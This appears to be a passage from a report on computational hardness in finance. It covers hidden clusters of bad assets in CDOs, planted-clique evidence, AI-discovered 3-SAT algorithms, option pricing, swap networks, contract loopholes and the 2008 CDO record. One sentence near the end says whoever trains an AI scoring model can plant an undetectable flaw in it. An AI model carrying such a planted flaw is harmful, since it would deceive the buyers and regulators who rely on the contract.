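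The smaller traps escape the test because similar clusters arise by chance in honest portfolios, not because they are computationally hard to find. For any 28 products in an honest portfolio, about 32,000 classes will appear in at least two of them by chance. Any 10,000 of those classes have at least 20,000 links to the 28 products, or more than 700 per product, compared with 600 in the trap. A buyer with unlimited computing power who searched for such clusters would find them everywhere. The argument that an unlimited buyer can rule out a trap requires *md* to be much larger than the number of lemon classes, and here it is only 1.7 times as large.

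So the constants that the theorems leave out determine the outcome at this size. A buyer of real CDOs might still be unable to find a trap. The 100-product trap adds fewer than seven four-cycles per million, and the test detects them only because the model specifies exactly how an honest seller behaves. An honest bank that fills its products month by month, so that products from the same month contain similar loans, could easily add far more four-cycles than the trap does.

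### Why NP-hardness is not enough

When the paper first appeared, one response was that computers often solve NP-hard problems in practice. A problem is NP-hard if a feasible algorithm for it would give feasible algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including many in scheduling and route planning. Finding the densest group of *k* nodes in a graph, known as Densest *k*-Subgraph, is NP-hard. Assuming that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, this means only that no feasible algorithm works on every graph. An algorithm could fail on a few contrived graphs and still solve nearly all the portfolios a seller would produce.

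A dishonest seller needs nearly every randomly generated portfolio to be hard to check. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a blog post about the paper, pointed out that the paper's assumption is about the average case. The blogger thought the problem was probably hard on average, but that someone was much more likely to find a better algorithm for it than to settle whether P equals NP.

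NP-hardness is also not enough because a buyer only needs to find a group much too dense to have arisen honestly, not the densest one. In May 2026, Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi noted in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* that nobody had proved it NP-hard to come within even a factor of 1.001 of the densest group. The best feasible algorithm, from Bhaskara and colleagues, guarantees only a factor of about *v*^(1/4) for *v* nodes, or around 32 for a million. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with stronger assumptions. The May paper lists three that would make it infeasible to come within any constant factor: that random logic puzzles are hard to refute, that planted cliques are hard to find, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

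### Evidence about planted patterns

A clique is a group of nodes in which every node has a link to every other. In the planted clique problem, someone builds a random graph of *v* nodes in which each possible link appears with probability 1/2, and may then add a clique of *k* nodes. *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm, 2020) describes how large the added clique must be to stand out and how large it must be to find. In a graph of a million nodes, a clique of about 42, a little more than 2 log *v*, is already too big to have arisen by chance. But the known feasible methods need a clique of around √*v*, or 1,000 nodes.

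For smaller cliques, the best known algorithms guess about log *v* members and check whether their common neighbours form a clique, or use another method that takes about as long. The running time is *v* to a power that grows with log *v*, which is less than exponential but still infeasible. According to the 2020 paper, sum-of-squares methods, a powerful family that includes semidefinite programming, provably cannot do much better.

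The evidence that planted dense subgraphs are hard to find was weaker. Manurangsi and colleagues wrote that there was still little evidence for hardness in the cases the log-density rule predicts to be hard. At that time, nobody had even shown that strong semidefinite programs fail on those cases.

Much of the later evidence comes from low-degree tests, which compute a polynomial of limited degree from the links in a graph. Counting four-cycles is one such test. Researchers show that no such polynomial separates the random graph from the planted one, then conjecture that no other feasible test does either. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) proves limits on low-degree tests in this way and needs a conjecture to extend them to all feasible tests.

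The conjecture does not hold in every case. In 2025 researchers constructed a planted pattern that low-degree tests miss, but that an algorithm based on reconstructing polynomials from corrupted values finds much faster than the conjecture allowed. They designed the pattern for this purpose, and it does not resemble a cluster of lemons. Still, it shows that when low-degree tests fail on a portfolio, we have reason to expect other tests to fail too, but not proof that they will.

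No published result from October to December 2026 appears to break the planted clique or planted dense subgraph assumptions. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), from September, improves the algorithms for cliques of around √*v* nodes but does not refute the conjecture about smaller ones. It also uses the conjecture to argue that certain statistics are probably infeasible to compute, because they would detect smaller cliques. In November, *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* (2026) still reported no feasible algorithm for cliques that grow more slowly than √*v*. Also in November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) proposed an encryption scheme based partly on the conjecture.

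### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* true-or-false variables so that every clause is satisfied, where each clause contains three variables. The hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in *n*. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-discovered algorithms that refute it. The algorithms take time 2^(*O*(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*)), where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*.

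This removed one of the three assumptions on the May list, along with the original version of a theorem by Manurangsi (2016), in *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph*. The proof converts a 3-SAT formula into a graph. Each node assigns values to a fixed number of the variables. Two nodes are linked if their assignments agree and together break no clause. If the formula has a solution, all the nodes that match it form a large clique. If every assignment to the whole formula breaks a sizeable share of the clauses, every group of nodes the size of that clique is sparse. An algorithm that could tell dense groups from sparse ones would therefore solve 3-SAT too quickly.

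Manurangsi posted a repaired version the day after the refutation. It assumes only that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(*n*^(1−γ)) for any fixed γ above zero, an assumption the new algorithms do not contradict. Under this assumption, no feasible algorithm comes within a factor of 2^((log *v*)^(1−ε)) of the densest group. This factor is slightly smaller than the one the 2016 theorem ruled out, but it still grows without limit as graphs get larger.

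Brunner, Demaine and colleagues in the MIT Hardness Group show that the weaker assumption is equivalent to one Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990 (*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, November 2026). They use the weaker assumption to re-derive the result for Densest *k*-Subgraph, and find that many other results still hold with slightly smaller exponents. They also list assumptions to fall back on if this one fails too.

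The new algorithms currently have no practical use. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's method beats older ones. Even after improvements, and in a favourable case, the formula would need about 2^420 clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

None of this directly affects the dense subgraph assumption. The graphs in Manurangsi's proof come from logic formulas and are highly structured, so a buyer can infer nothing from their hardness about portfolios that a seller generates at random. Manurangsi calls the paper's hypothesis and the average-case assumptions that others have used "incomparable". A feasible algorithm that found unusually dense groups in every graph would also find them in portfolios, but a portfolio test might work only on random graphs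 and leave the worst-case theorems intact.

The autumn's results give some reason for less confidence. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes another long-standing assumption, about finding cliques in networks whose links join three or more nodes. It notes that AI-powered work had overturned several central hardness hypotheses within weeks, each time with an algebraic algorithm. Many algebraic methods fall outside the families of algorithms that provably fail on planted problems, and the 2025 counterexample to the low-degree conjecture was also algebraic.

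### What a new algorithm would do to oversight

Regulators could rely on hardness in two opposite ways. They might excuse a seller or a rating agency for missing a cluster of bad assets because no feasible test would have found it. A new detection algorithm would end that excuse, even for portfolios sold years earlier if someone had kept records of which assets each product contained. Or they might rely on hardness for protection, for example by requiring sellers to assign assets with a cryptographic random number generator whose output nobody can predict. An algorithm that broke the generator could let a seller steer bad assets into chosen products while appearing to follow the rule.

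If a trading firm found a test for dense clusters and kept it secret, it could also search other banks' portfolios for accidental clusters and bet against the products in those clusters.

A regulator can't use a theorem about growth rates to determine which portfolios are safe from such a search. Cryptographers face the same problem with factoring, and they deal with it partly by publishing challenge numbers and recording which ones people factor. The *Break-the-Bank Challenge* proposed something similar for dense subgraphs, with code that would generate test portfolios for anyone to attack. A record of attacks on portfolios of realistic size would give regulators better evidence than the asymptotic assumption, though they would have to keep updating the record as algorithms improved.

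## Other contract properties that are hard to check

Even a fully informed buyer may be unable to compute some properties of a contract, such as whether a CDO portfolio contains a hidden cluster. Researchers have proved similar results about the price of a single contract, how a network of banks settles its debts, and what a contract written as a program will do in every case. Most of these results show only that some contracts are hard to check, and they matter more if a seller can produce the hard ones on purpose.

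### The price of nested options

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, and a compound option is an option on another option. Braverman and Pasricha's *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* (2014) proved that compound options can be infeasible to price even when the buyer and seller share a perfect model of the future. A seller with more computing power than the buyer can therefore have an advantage without any private information about the assets.

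A small example shows how nesting changes a price. Suppose a security pays $1 if two coin tosses match. An inner option gives its holder the right, after the first toss, to sell two of these securities for 50 cents each. An outer option gives its holder the right, before the first toss, to sell two inner options for 50 cents each. The security is worth 50 cents after the first toss, whatever the result, so the inner option is worthless. The outer option is worth $1, because its holder can sell two worthless inner options for 50 cents each.

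Now suppose the security pays only if both tosses come up heads. After a first toss of heads, the security is worth 50 cents and the inner option is worthless. After tails, the security is worthless and the inner option is worth $1. Before the first toss, the inner option is worth 50 cents on average, so the outer option is worth nothing.

Braverman and Pasricha show that, although the real tosses are random, the outer option is worth $1 if its holder could force a payment in an imaginary game, and nothing otherwise. In this game, an opponent representing the market chooses the first toss to try to stop the security from paying, then the holder chooses the second to try to make it pay. In the first example, the holder can always match the opponent's choice, so the option is worth $1. In the second, the opponent can choose tails, so the option is worth nothing. With more layers, the two players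 take more turns.

Working out who can win such games is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. A feasible algorithm for any PSPACE-hard problem would give feasible algorithms for every problem in PSPACE, including the NP-complete ones. Computer scientists also believe that many PSPACE problems lack certificates, which are short proofs that a computer can feasibly check. A seller who had worked out the price of a compound option might therefore have no short proof to show a buyer.

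Nesting can also make a price depend on extremely unlikely events. Braverman and Pasricha build a chain of call options (rights to buy) in which each layer doubles the importance of a possible failure. A chain of 30 such options is worth $1 if the underlying security always pays $1, but nothing if the security fails for one of the billion or so possible sequences of 30 coin tosses.

Thirty layers with one toss each would still be easy to price, since a laptop can go through a billion sequences. Contracts with fewer layers can be much harder to price if many outcomes are possible between one layer and the next. To study these, Braverman and Pasricha assume that the buyer can only simulate the market, as traders usually do for complicated securities. Each layer pays nothing if the value of the layer below is under some level *p*, pays in full if it is above *p* + δ, and pays proportionally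 in between. Telling *p* from *p* + δ takes about *p*/δ² simulations, and with *k* layers the number grows to about *p*/δ^(2*k*).

If δ is one thousandth and we ignore constant factors, the work grows as follows. The times assume that the buyer runs a billion simulations a second and the seller runs a thousand times as many.

| Layers | Simulations | Buyer's time | Seller's time |
|---|---|---|---|
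| 1 | 10^6 | a thousandth of a second | a millionth of a second |
| 2 | 10^12 | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 3 | 10^18 | 32 years | 12 days |
| 4 | 10^24 | 32 million years | 32,000 years |

At three layers, the seller can price the contract but the buyer can't. Braverman and Pasricha suggest that this could partly explain why financial firms spend so much on computing. Their lower bound doesn't rely on any unproved assumption, so no new algorithm can overturn it as long as the buyer can only simulate.

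The prices of these contracts are very sensitive to the chance that the underlying debt pays, though. With three layers, changing that chance by about one billionth can move the price from nothing to the full amount. No real model of debt is that accurate, so a buyer would have good reason to refuse the contract even if its price were easy to compute. Braverman and Pasricha partly address this problem by analysing a version in which every layer is worth either 0 or 1 when its price matters, so tiny differences are not amplified. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of layers.

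### Whether a network of banks can settle its debts

A credit default swap is simple to price on its own if the buyer knows how likely the borrower and the swap's seller are to default. The difficulty comes from combining swaps with ordinary debts. After a shock, a regulator may need to solve the clearing problem, which means working out which banks are in default and what share of its debts each bank can pay (its recovery rate). If the banks have only ordinary debts to each other, the problem always has a solution and a feasible algorithm finds it.

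With swaps, there may be no solution at all. Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2020), in *Default Ambiguity*, give an example with four banks, called A, B, C and D:

- B owes A $2, and A owes D $1. Neither A nor B has any other assets.
- C, which has plenty of money, has sold B a swap on A. It pays $6 times the share of A's debts that A fails to pay.
- A bank that defaults loses half of the money coming in to it, through legal costs and delays for example.

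If A pays D in full, the swap pays nothing, so B has no money to pay A, and A cannot pay D. If A defaults, it must be receiving less than $1, and it loses half of that, so it pays less than half of its debt. The swap then pays B more than $3, B pays A the full $2, and A has enough to pay D in full. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

If defaulting cost nothing, A could pay 6/7 of its debt. The swap would pay B 6/7 of a dollar, B would pass this to A, and A would pass it to D. Default costs make this partial payment impossible.

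These contracts could arise for ordinary reasons. B might have borrowed from A and later bet on A's default, before a shock wiped out both banks' other assets. Neither bank would see the problem from its own books. In effect, A holds a swap on itself, because its default triggers the payment that rescues it.

A regulator could settle the contracts one at a time, but the order would determine who gets the money. If A's debt is settled first, A defaults, B collects $6 from the swap and pays A $2, leaving A with $2 and B with $4. If B's debt is settled first, both banks default, and B ends up with the whole $6. In practice, committees that include the most active dealers decide whether a default has triggered a swap, so some members may have a stake in the decision.

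*The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (2017), by the same authors, proves that deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete when there are default costs. The proof builds logic circuits out of banks, where a bank that pays its debts stands for "true" and one that pays almost nothing stands for "false". Two banks with swaps on each other can serve as an input, because either one can survive if the other defaults.

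A bank can act as a logic gate if it owes $1 and holds a $2 swap on each of two other banks. If either of those banks pays almost nothing, the swap on it pays nearly $2 and the first bank can pay its debt. If both pay in full, the first bank receives nothing and defaults. The first bank therefore acts as a "not both" gate, and any logic circuit can be built from such gates. The last step adds a loop like the one in the four-bank example, which has a solution only if the circuit's output is true. A method that could decide, for any such network, whether it has a solution could then also decide, for any logic circuit, whether it can output "true".

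Allowing small errors in the recovery rates does not make the problem feasible. Without default costs, a solution always exists, but finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete. That makes it about as hard as finding equilibria in general games, another problem with no known feasible algorithm.

The difficulty disappears if nobody can hold a naked swap, meaning a swap on more of a borrower's debt than the holder owns. Suppose a bank has lent A $6 and holds a $6 swap on A. If A pays a share *r* of its debts, the bank gets 6*r* from A and 6(1 − *r*) from the swap, provided the swap's seller can pay. The total is $6 whatever A pays, so the bank never gains from A's default. When every swap is covered in this way, one bank's losses never help another bank.

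Without naked swaps, a regulator can start by assuming that every bank pays in full, lower the recovery rates of those that cannot, and repeat. The rates only go down, and Schuldenzucker and colleagues prove that this method approximates a solution in feasible time. If banks hold naked swaps, one bank's default can rescue another, so the calculation may cycle without reaching a solution.

Naked swaps are common. Eric Dinallo, then New York's insurance superintendent, said they made up 80% of all outstanding swaps around the time of the financial crisis. Routing contracts through a central clearing house, one of the main reforms after the crisis, does not guarantee a solution in the model. A 2018 talk, *Dangerous Derivatives*, concluded that regulators could not easily include swaps in stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a crisis. A European Central Bank framework for such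 tests covers 144 banks, so there are about 2 × 10^43 possible sets of defaulting banks.

Financial networks can be hard to check even without swaps. Hemenway and Khanna, in *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (2015), studied institutions that own parts of one another and found that estimating how many failures a small shock could cause can be infeasible. The regulator knows the size of the shock but not which banks it will hit. If it could hit any 20 of 100 banks, there are about 5 × 10^20 combinations to consider. Schuldenzucker and colleagues point out that with swaps, the problem is hard even when the regulator knows which banks the shock has hit.

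### What a contract will do in every case

Some contracts are computer programs that make payments automatically. No tool can determine, for every such program, whether it can ever pay the seller more than $1 million. This follows from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, which shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

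For any program, someone can write a contract that runs it and pays the seller $2 million if it finishes. A tool that could check every contract could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Unlimited computing power would not help a buyer facing this problem, though it would help the buyer of a CDO. But a tool can give correct answers about many contracts if it is allowed to answer "don't know" about others.

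Rice's theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. A contract language can avoid this by banning loops or limiting the number of steps, so that every contract finishes. A checker could then, in principle, run the contract on every possible input, but there may be too many to try. A contract that depends on 100 yes-or-no events has about 10^30 possible inputs. Deciding whether any input triggers a certain payment is NP-complete even for contracts without loops.

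Restricting a contract's form can also make checking feasible. *Contract as Automaton* (2015), a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, represents a financial contract as a finite-state machine, which is a list of the situations the contract can be in, such as "payment overdue", with rules for how events move it from one to another. With 1,000 situations and 20 kinds of event, a computer has only 20,000 moves to examine and can quickly find whether any series of events leads to a particular outcome. However, the list can become very long, since keeping track of 30 independent yes-or-no facts takes more than a billion situations.

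Contracts in ordinary language can also have effects their writers did not expect. In *Loopholes in Complex Contracts*, Ayotte and Badawi describe a $1.5 billion loan to the clothing company J. Crew. The lenders held the company's trademarks as collateral, and the agreement restricted moving them. In 2016 the company moved $250 million of this collateral out of the lenders' reach by combining two exceptions its advisers had found. One allowed a limited investment in a certain kind of subsidiary, and the other let that subsidiary pass the proceeds on without limit. The second exception, quoted in a summary published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2024), relies on several defined terms and refers to other sections of the agreement.

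The section on investments had 21 exceptions, which make only 210 pairs, so checking every pair was computationally feasible. The lenders could have found the loophole by reading the agreement closely enough, as J. Crew's advisers did.

Ayotte and Badawi also simulated how loopholes develop. Each simulated contract had 128 terms telling an agent how to move around a board and when it was free to invest. Over 300 generations of 200 contracts, the simulation combined terms from the more successful contracts and occasionally changed a term at random. The contracts improved by allowing more good investments while blocking bad ones. But they also became more fragile. Loosening the single most dangerous term did more damage in later generations because the agent had more freedom to exploit the mistake. The simulated drafting process cannot foresee loopholes, so the simulation may exaggerate the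 problem for contracts with careful drafters.

Adding terms can create a loophole even when every term is correct. *Loopholes*, by Chung and Fortnow, models a legislator who writes a law and a judge who later applies it. The legislator knows of one act that should be illegal and thinks there is an even chance that a second exists. If the law only bans "unfair" acts, the judge has to examine each case. If it names the known act, the judge may assume that the legislator thought of everything and allow any act it doesn't name.

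Suppose a judge who examines a case gets it right 95% of the time. With the vague law, the legislator then expects a wrong decision 5% of the time. If the law names the known act and the judge allows everything else, the decision is wrong when the second bad act exists (probability 1/2) and is the one that comes to court (probability 1/4), which happens 12.5% of the time. The legislator therefore does better to leave the known act out, as long as examining a case takes enough effort that the judge avoids it when the law looks thorough.

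Adding a sentence to say that the list is incomplete does not help in this model. A legislator who had thought of more acts would want to add the same sentence, so the judge learns nothing from it. Chung and Fortnow apply the argument to merger contracts, which often let a party withdraw after a "material" adverse change without listing what counts. A tool that checked only a contract's text would miss this kind of loophole, which depends on what a judge infers from the list.

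### Hardness that a designer can aim for

NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness are about the worst case. The swap networks in the proof contain banks arranged as logic gates, and nobody has shown that real markets contain anything similar. Braverman and Pasricha describe typical cases as the most important question their work leaves open. (Neither hardness result depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.)

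To profit from hardness, a seller needs a way to create a contract whose value the seller knows but nobody else can compute. The factoring derivative works this way, and so do planted dense subgraphs, if the assumption about them holds at the relevant sizes. A worst-case theorem does not provide such a method, but a seller who already has one can use the theorem's proof to disguise it, because the proofs show how to turn any logic formula into a compound option or a swap network. For example, a seller could multiply two large primes and build an option that is worth $1 only if the product has no factor ending in 3.

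The size of this disguise would make it easy to notice. Each prime factor of a 1,000-digit number has about 1,660 binary digits, so the option would need roughly that many layers. A swap network that multiplied two such primes by the schoolbook method would need tens of millions of logic gates, each made of several banks.

Braverman and Pasricha's contracts with three or four layers are a more practical template for a dishonest seller. The hard cases in their proof are random, so a seller could produce them at will. But the proof assumes that the buyer can only run the market model and observe the results, so a buyer who can read the model's code might find a shortcut.

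Reading a contract's code may not be enough to check it if its payments depend on a trained AI model, such as one that scores borrowers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a flaw in it that no feasible test will find.

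## The record of opaque structured products before and after 2008

Investors lost about $420 billion on CDOs made largely from US mortgage bonds in the financial crisis that began in 2007. The banks that built these CDOs could influence which bonds went into each one, as the seller can in the tampering model, so they could have planted a trap. The evidence since then points mostly to simpler ways of hiding bad assets, and to mistakes that nobody needed to hide.

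### Losses on mortgage CDOs

To make these CDOs, banks first pooled home loans and sold tranches of each pool as mortgage bonds. The safest bonds, which rating agencies graded AAA, sold easily. Few investors wanted the bonds graded BBB, near the bottom of investment grade, so banks pooled those into CDOs, divided the payments into tranches again, and obtained AAA ratings for most of the new securities.

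*Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) identified 727 CDOs that the mortgage desks of the big investment banks traded, with a total face value of $641 billion. It estimated that investors would lose 65% of their principal. By March 2011, 71% of those losses had already happened, so only the remaining 29% were forecast.

| Group of CDOs or tranches | Average share of principal lost |
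|---|---|
| CDOs issued from 1999 to 2003 | 20% to 29%, depending on the year |
| CDOs issued in 2004 | 44% |
| CDOs issued in 2007 | 84% |
| Senior AAA tranches, all years | 55% |
| Junior AAA tranches, all years | 80% |
| Tranches with lower ratings, all years | over 90% |

The AAA CDO tranches did so badly because their protection was weaker than it looked. In early 2007, analysts generally expected losses of 3% to 5% on subprime loans, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. Loan losses had to reach 23% before AAA subprime bonds lost anything, but losses of 8% would wipe out the BBB bonds. The junior AAA tranche of a typical CDO made from BBB bonds had a 25% cushion, which seemed similar to the 23% protecting AAA subprime bonds. But this cushion covered losses on the BBB bonds, not the loans, and those bonds could lose everything while most borrowers were still paying.

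Suppose the BBB bonds from each pool absorb losses between 5% and 8% of the loans (the 5% is invented). If the loans lose 5%, the CDO pays in full. If they lose 5.75%, the bonds have lost a quarter of their value and the junior AAA tranche has no cushion left. If they lose 8%, the entire CDO is worthless, while investors in the AAA mortgage bonds have still lost nothing.

This example assumes that every pool suffers the same losses. The rating agencies assumed that losses on different bonds would be weakly related, and rated CDOs more favorably for holding bonds from different dealers. But each mortgage bond already contained loans from many parts of the country, because the agencies rewarded geographic diversity too. Bonds from different dealers therefore resembled one another, and a national fall in house prices would hurt them all.

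The earliest of these CDOs held more varied assets. Mortgage-related securities made up only 21% of those issued in 1999 and 2000. After aircraft leases and loans on manufactured homes did badly in the recession that followed, managers moved into home loans, which had performed well. By 2006, subprime bonds and tranches of other CDOs dominated the market.

Banks also reused the same bonds. Cordell and colleagues found 5,496 BBB subprime bonds in the 727 CDOs, where they appeared 36,901 times, or almost seven times each on average. Some CDOs held part of a bond, and others held credit default swaps that copied its gains and losses, so bonds worth $64 billion became $140 billion of CDO assets. Banks put most of the lower CDO tranches into other CDOs, including CDO-squareds.

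Cordell and colleagues traced all this through the bonds' identification numbers and concluded that "everything was public and, therefore, knowable at any time". That is generous, because they needed a commercial database and the skill to use it, had to remove duplicate entries for swaps, and found no list of assets for ten of the CDOs. Those ten did significantly worse than the others, even after adjusting for other features. Still, the tracing was computationally feasible, and an investor with the database could have found out before the crash how often a bond appeared elsewhere.

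### Ratings that small errors could overturn

An investor who relied on the ratings relied on estimates of how often loans would default and whether they would default together. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, simulated what happens to ratings when these estimates are slightly wrong. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and a bond that defaulted would pay back half its value. Defaults had a correlation of 0.2 within a pool and were independent across pools.

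Each pool became a CDO with three tranches. The junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche took the next 6%, and the senior tranche took the rest. Coval and colleagues then combined the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared, divided the same way. They rated every tranche by comparing its simulated chance of loss with the historical default rates for each rating.

| Tranche | Rating if 5% of bonds default | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
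|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, middle | BBB | B | CCC | CC |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared, middle | AAA | BBB | below the scale | below the scale |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

(The letters leave out pluses and minuses.)

Raising the default rate from 5% to 7.5% would have barely changed the ratings of the underlying bonds, but it would have lowered the middle tranche of the CDO-squared from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche would have lost half its expected payments. The senior tranche of the ordinary CDO was much less sensitive to defaults. Doubling the default rate would have lowered its rating but reduced its expected payments by only 0.01%.

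Default correlation also mattered. When Coval and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 0.6 within each pool, the middle tranche of the CDO-squared lost 25% of its expected payments. The expected number of defaults stayed the same, but defaults came in clusters large enough to exhaust the junior tranches.

CDOs made from mortgage bonds were already more like the CDO-squareds in this simulation, because mortgage bonds are tranches of a pool. Large-scale subprime lending was also recent, so the agencies had few historical defaults to learn from. An honest bank and an honest agency could therefore have produced an AAA security that later became worthless, since the threshold that makes a booby trap profitable also increases the losses from honest mistakes.

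The agencies didn't always follow their own models, though. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. Their working paper put the average excess at 12.1%. The excess was largest for CDOs where the model allowed only a small AAA tranche, and CDOs with a larger excess later suffered worse downgrades.

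Some of this may have come from competition for business. According to *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, agencies adjusted their results upwards when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. Investors paid extra for AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P, but those tranches defaulted more often than tranches rated by only one of the two. An investor could have noticed the adjustments by running the agency's model and comparing its output with the published rating, but not from the AAA rating alone.

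### False information about the loans

Some of the information behind the ratings was also wrong. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, compared what investors had been told about each loan with a credit bureau's records and found that sellers had misstated the borrower's housing equity in 7% to 14% of loans. A borrower with an undisclosed second mortgage, for example, has less equity than the seller reported and more reason to stop paying if house prices fall. The misrepresented loans defaulted 70% more often than similar loans.

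Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, looked for undisclosed second mortgages, overstated appraisals, and investors who falsely claimed they would live in the house. About 48% of the loans showed at least one of these signs, and those loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent. In two-thirds of the cases with an undisclosed second mortgage, the same lender had made both loans, so it could have found the second mortgage in its own files.

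Whether sellers falsified the records specifically to fool investors is less clear. Piskorski and colleagues conclude that the misrepresentation probably happened late, as the loans passed from lenders towards investors. But Yavas and Zhu (2024), in *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, found that lenders failed to record more than 40% of second mortgages even on loans they kept. This suggests that some of the errors arose early and hurt the lenders too.

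Economists at the Federal Reserve have also questioned how much the false information mattered. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a blog post by Paul Willen and two colleagues, responded to an early version of the paper by Piskorski and colleagues. In that version, at most 15% of loans for house purchases were misrepresented, and those defaulted 1.6 times as often as the rest. An investor who believed every loan record would underestimate defaults by a factor of 0.85 + 0.15 × 1.6 = 1.09, so a forecast of 8% should have been 8.72%. Actual defaults on subprime loans from 2006 exceeded expectations by about 40 percentage points, of which the false records could explain at most 0.72 points.

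If defaults rose as much as delinquencies, the same calculation with Griffin and Maturana's higher figures gives a factor of 0.52 + 0.48 × 1.51, or about 1.24. The forecast of 8% should then have been about 10%. That difference of about 2 points is still a small part of the 40 points.

Willen and colleagues blame mistaken beliefs about house prices instead. In 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated that subprime securities would lose about 17% in a "meltdown" in which prices fell 5% a year for three years. Prices actually fell about twice as fast, and the expected losses came to about 23%. The analysts understood fairly well what would happen if prices fell, but thought a fall was unlikely. Investors also based their forecasts on how earlier loans had performed, so the forecasts already reflected any constant level of misreporting.

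This argument is strong for mortgages but weaker for CDOs, because a small change in mortgage losses can have a large effect on a CDO. In the example where BBB bonds absorb losses between 5% and 8%, raising a 5% loss by a factor of 1.24 would cost the CDO about 40% of its value, enough to reach the AAA tranche. The calculation also treats house prices as independent of fraud. UT News' *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020) reports on a review by Griffin, who found signs that fraud had inflated the housing bubble and made the crash steeper.

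The size of the misreporting is also uncertain. A second Atlanta Fed post (2013) reported that second mortgages appeared in the investors' data but not in the credit bureau's records just as often as the reverse. Some mismatches must therefore be errors in the bureau's data, and the post described the public property records that Griffin and Maturana used as more reliable. But at least some of the misreporting was deliberate. According to UT News, many underwriters at investment banks admitted in legal settlements that they had knowingly put false figures into prospectuses.

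### How Goldman's Abacus deal hid its selection

The Abacus deal shows how little a seller may need to hide. In late 2006, the hedge fund Paulson wanted to bet that BBB mortgage bonds would fail. Goldman Sachs arranged a synthetic CDO, which holds credit default swaps on bonds instead of the bonds themselves. Its investors earn money if the bonds do well, and whoever takes the other side of the swaps earns money if they do badly.

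The SEC (2010) alleged that Paulson had helped to choose the bonds by identifying more than 100 that it expected to fail. Paulson favoured bonds backed by adjustable-rate loans to borrowers with low credit scores, on houses in states such as California and Florida where prices had risen quickly. Goldman sent a list of 123 bonds to ACA, an experienced CDO manager that was to be the official selector.

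ACA proposed 86 bonds, including 55 from Paulson's list. After a meeting in February 2007, Paulson struck eight of ACA's recommendations from a revised list. An ACA employee asked why all the deals from Wells Fargo, generally seen as one of the better subprime lenders, had been removed. The two firms eventually agreed on 90 bonds.

Paulson was buying protection against losses on the portfolio. According to the complaint, ACA thought that Paulson's interests matched the investors' because Goldman had let it believe that Paulson would put about $200 million into the junior tranche.

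Goldman's term sheet, a 65-page presentation and a 178-page offering memorandum all described ACA as the selector, and none of them mentioned Paulson. The German bank IKB bought $150 million of the AAA notes and lost almost everything within months. ACA's parent company insured the largest and safest slice of the deal, worth $909 million, and the Dutch bank ABN Amro covered the risk that the parent could not pay. When the parent could not pay, ABN's new owner paid Goldman $841 million to end the contract. Most of the money from both banks went to Paulson, which made about $1 billion.

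Rating agencies had downgraded 83% of the bonds within six months of the sale, and 99% within about nine. The material Goldman prepared for IKB in February 2007 listed the bonds in the portfolio. Goldman did not disclose that someone betting against the deal had helped to choose them, though it could have done so in one sentence.

This also explains why Goldman wanted ACA's name on the documents. Buyers have reason to distrust a seller's choice of assets for a single CDO, and IKB had told Goldman that it no longer wanted CDOs unless an independent manager selected the assets. Goldman therefore presented ACA, which buyers trusted, as the selector.

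Goldman settled in July 2010 for $550 million without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the SEC's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. and Fabrice Tourre* (2010), $250 million was for investors and $300 million for the US Treasury. Goldman acknowledged in its own statement that its marketing materials "contained incomplete information" and that leaving out Paulson's role had been a mistake.

### Whether anyone planted a trap

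No published investigation appears to show that a bank used a computationally hard pattern to hide bad assets in its CDOs. There are some reasons to think a bank could have done so unnoticed. Banks decided which bonds to offer to CDOs, and the bonds overlapped heavily. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* notes that the rating agencies' simulations did not test for dense subgraphs, and nobody else is known to have looked for them before the sales.

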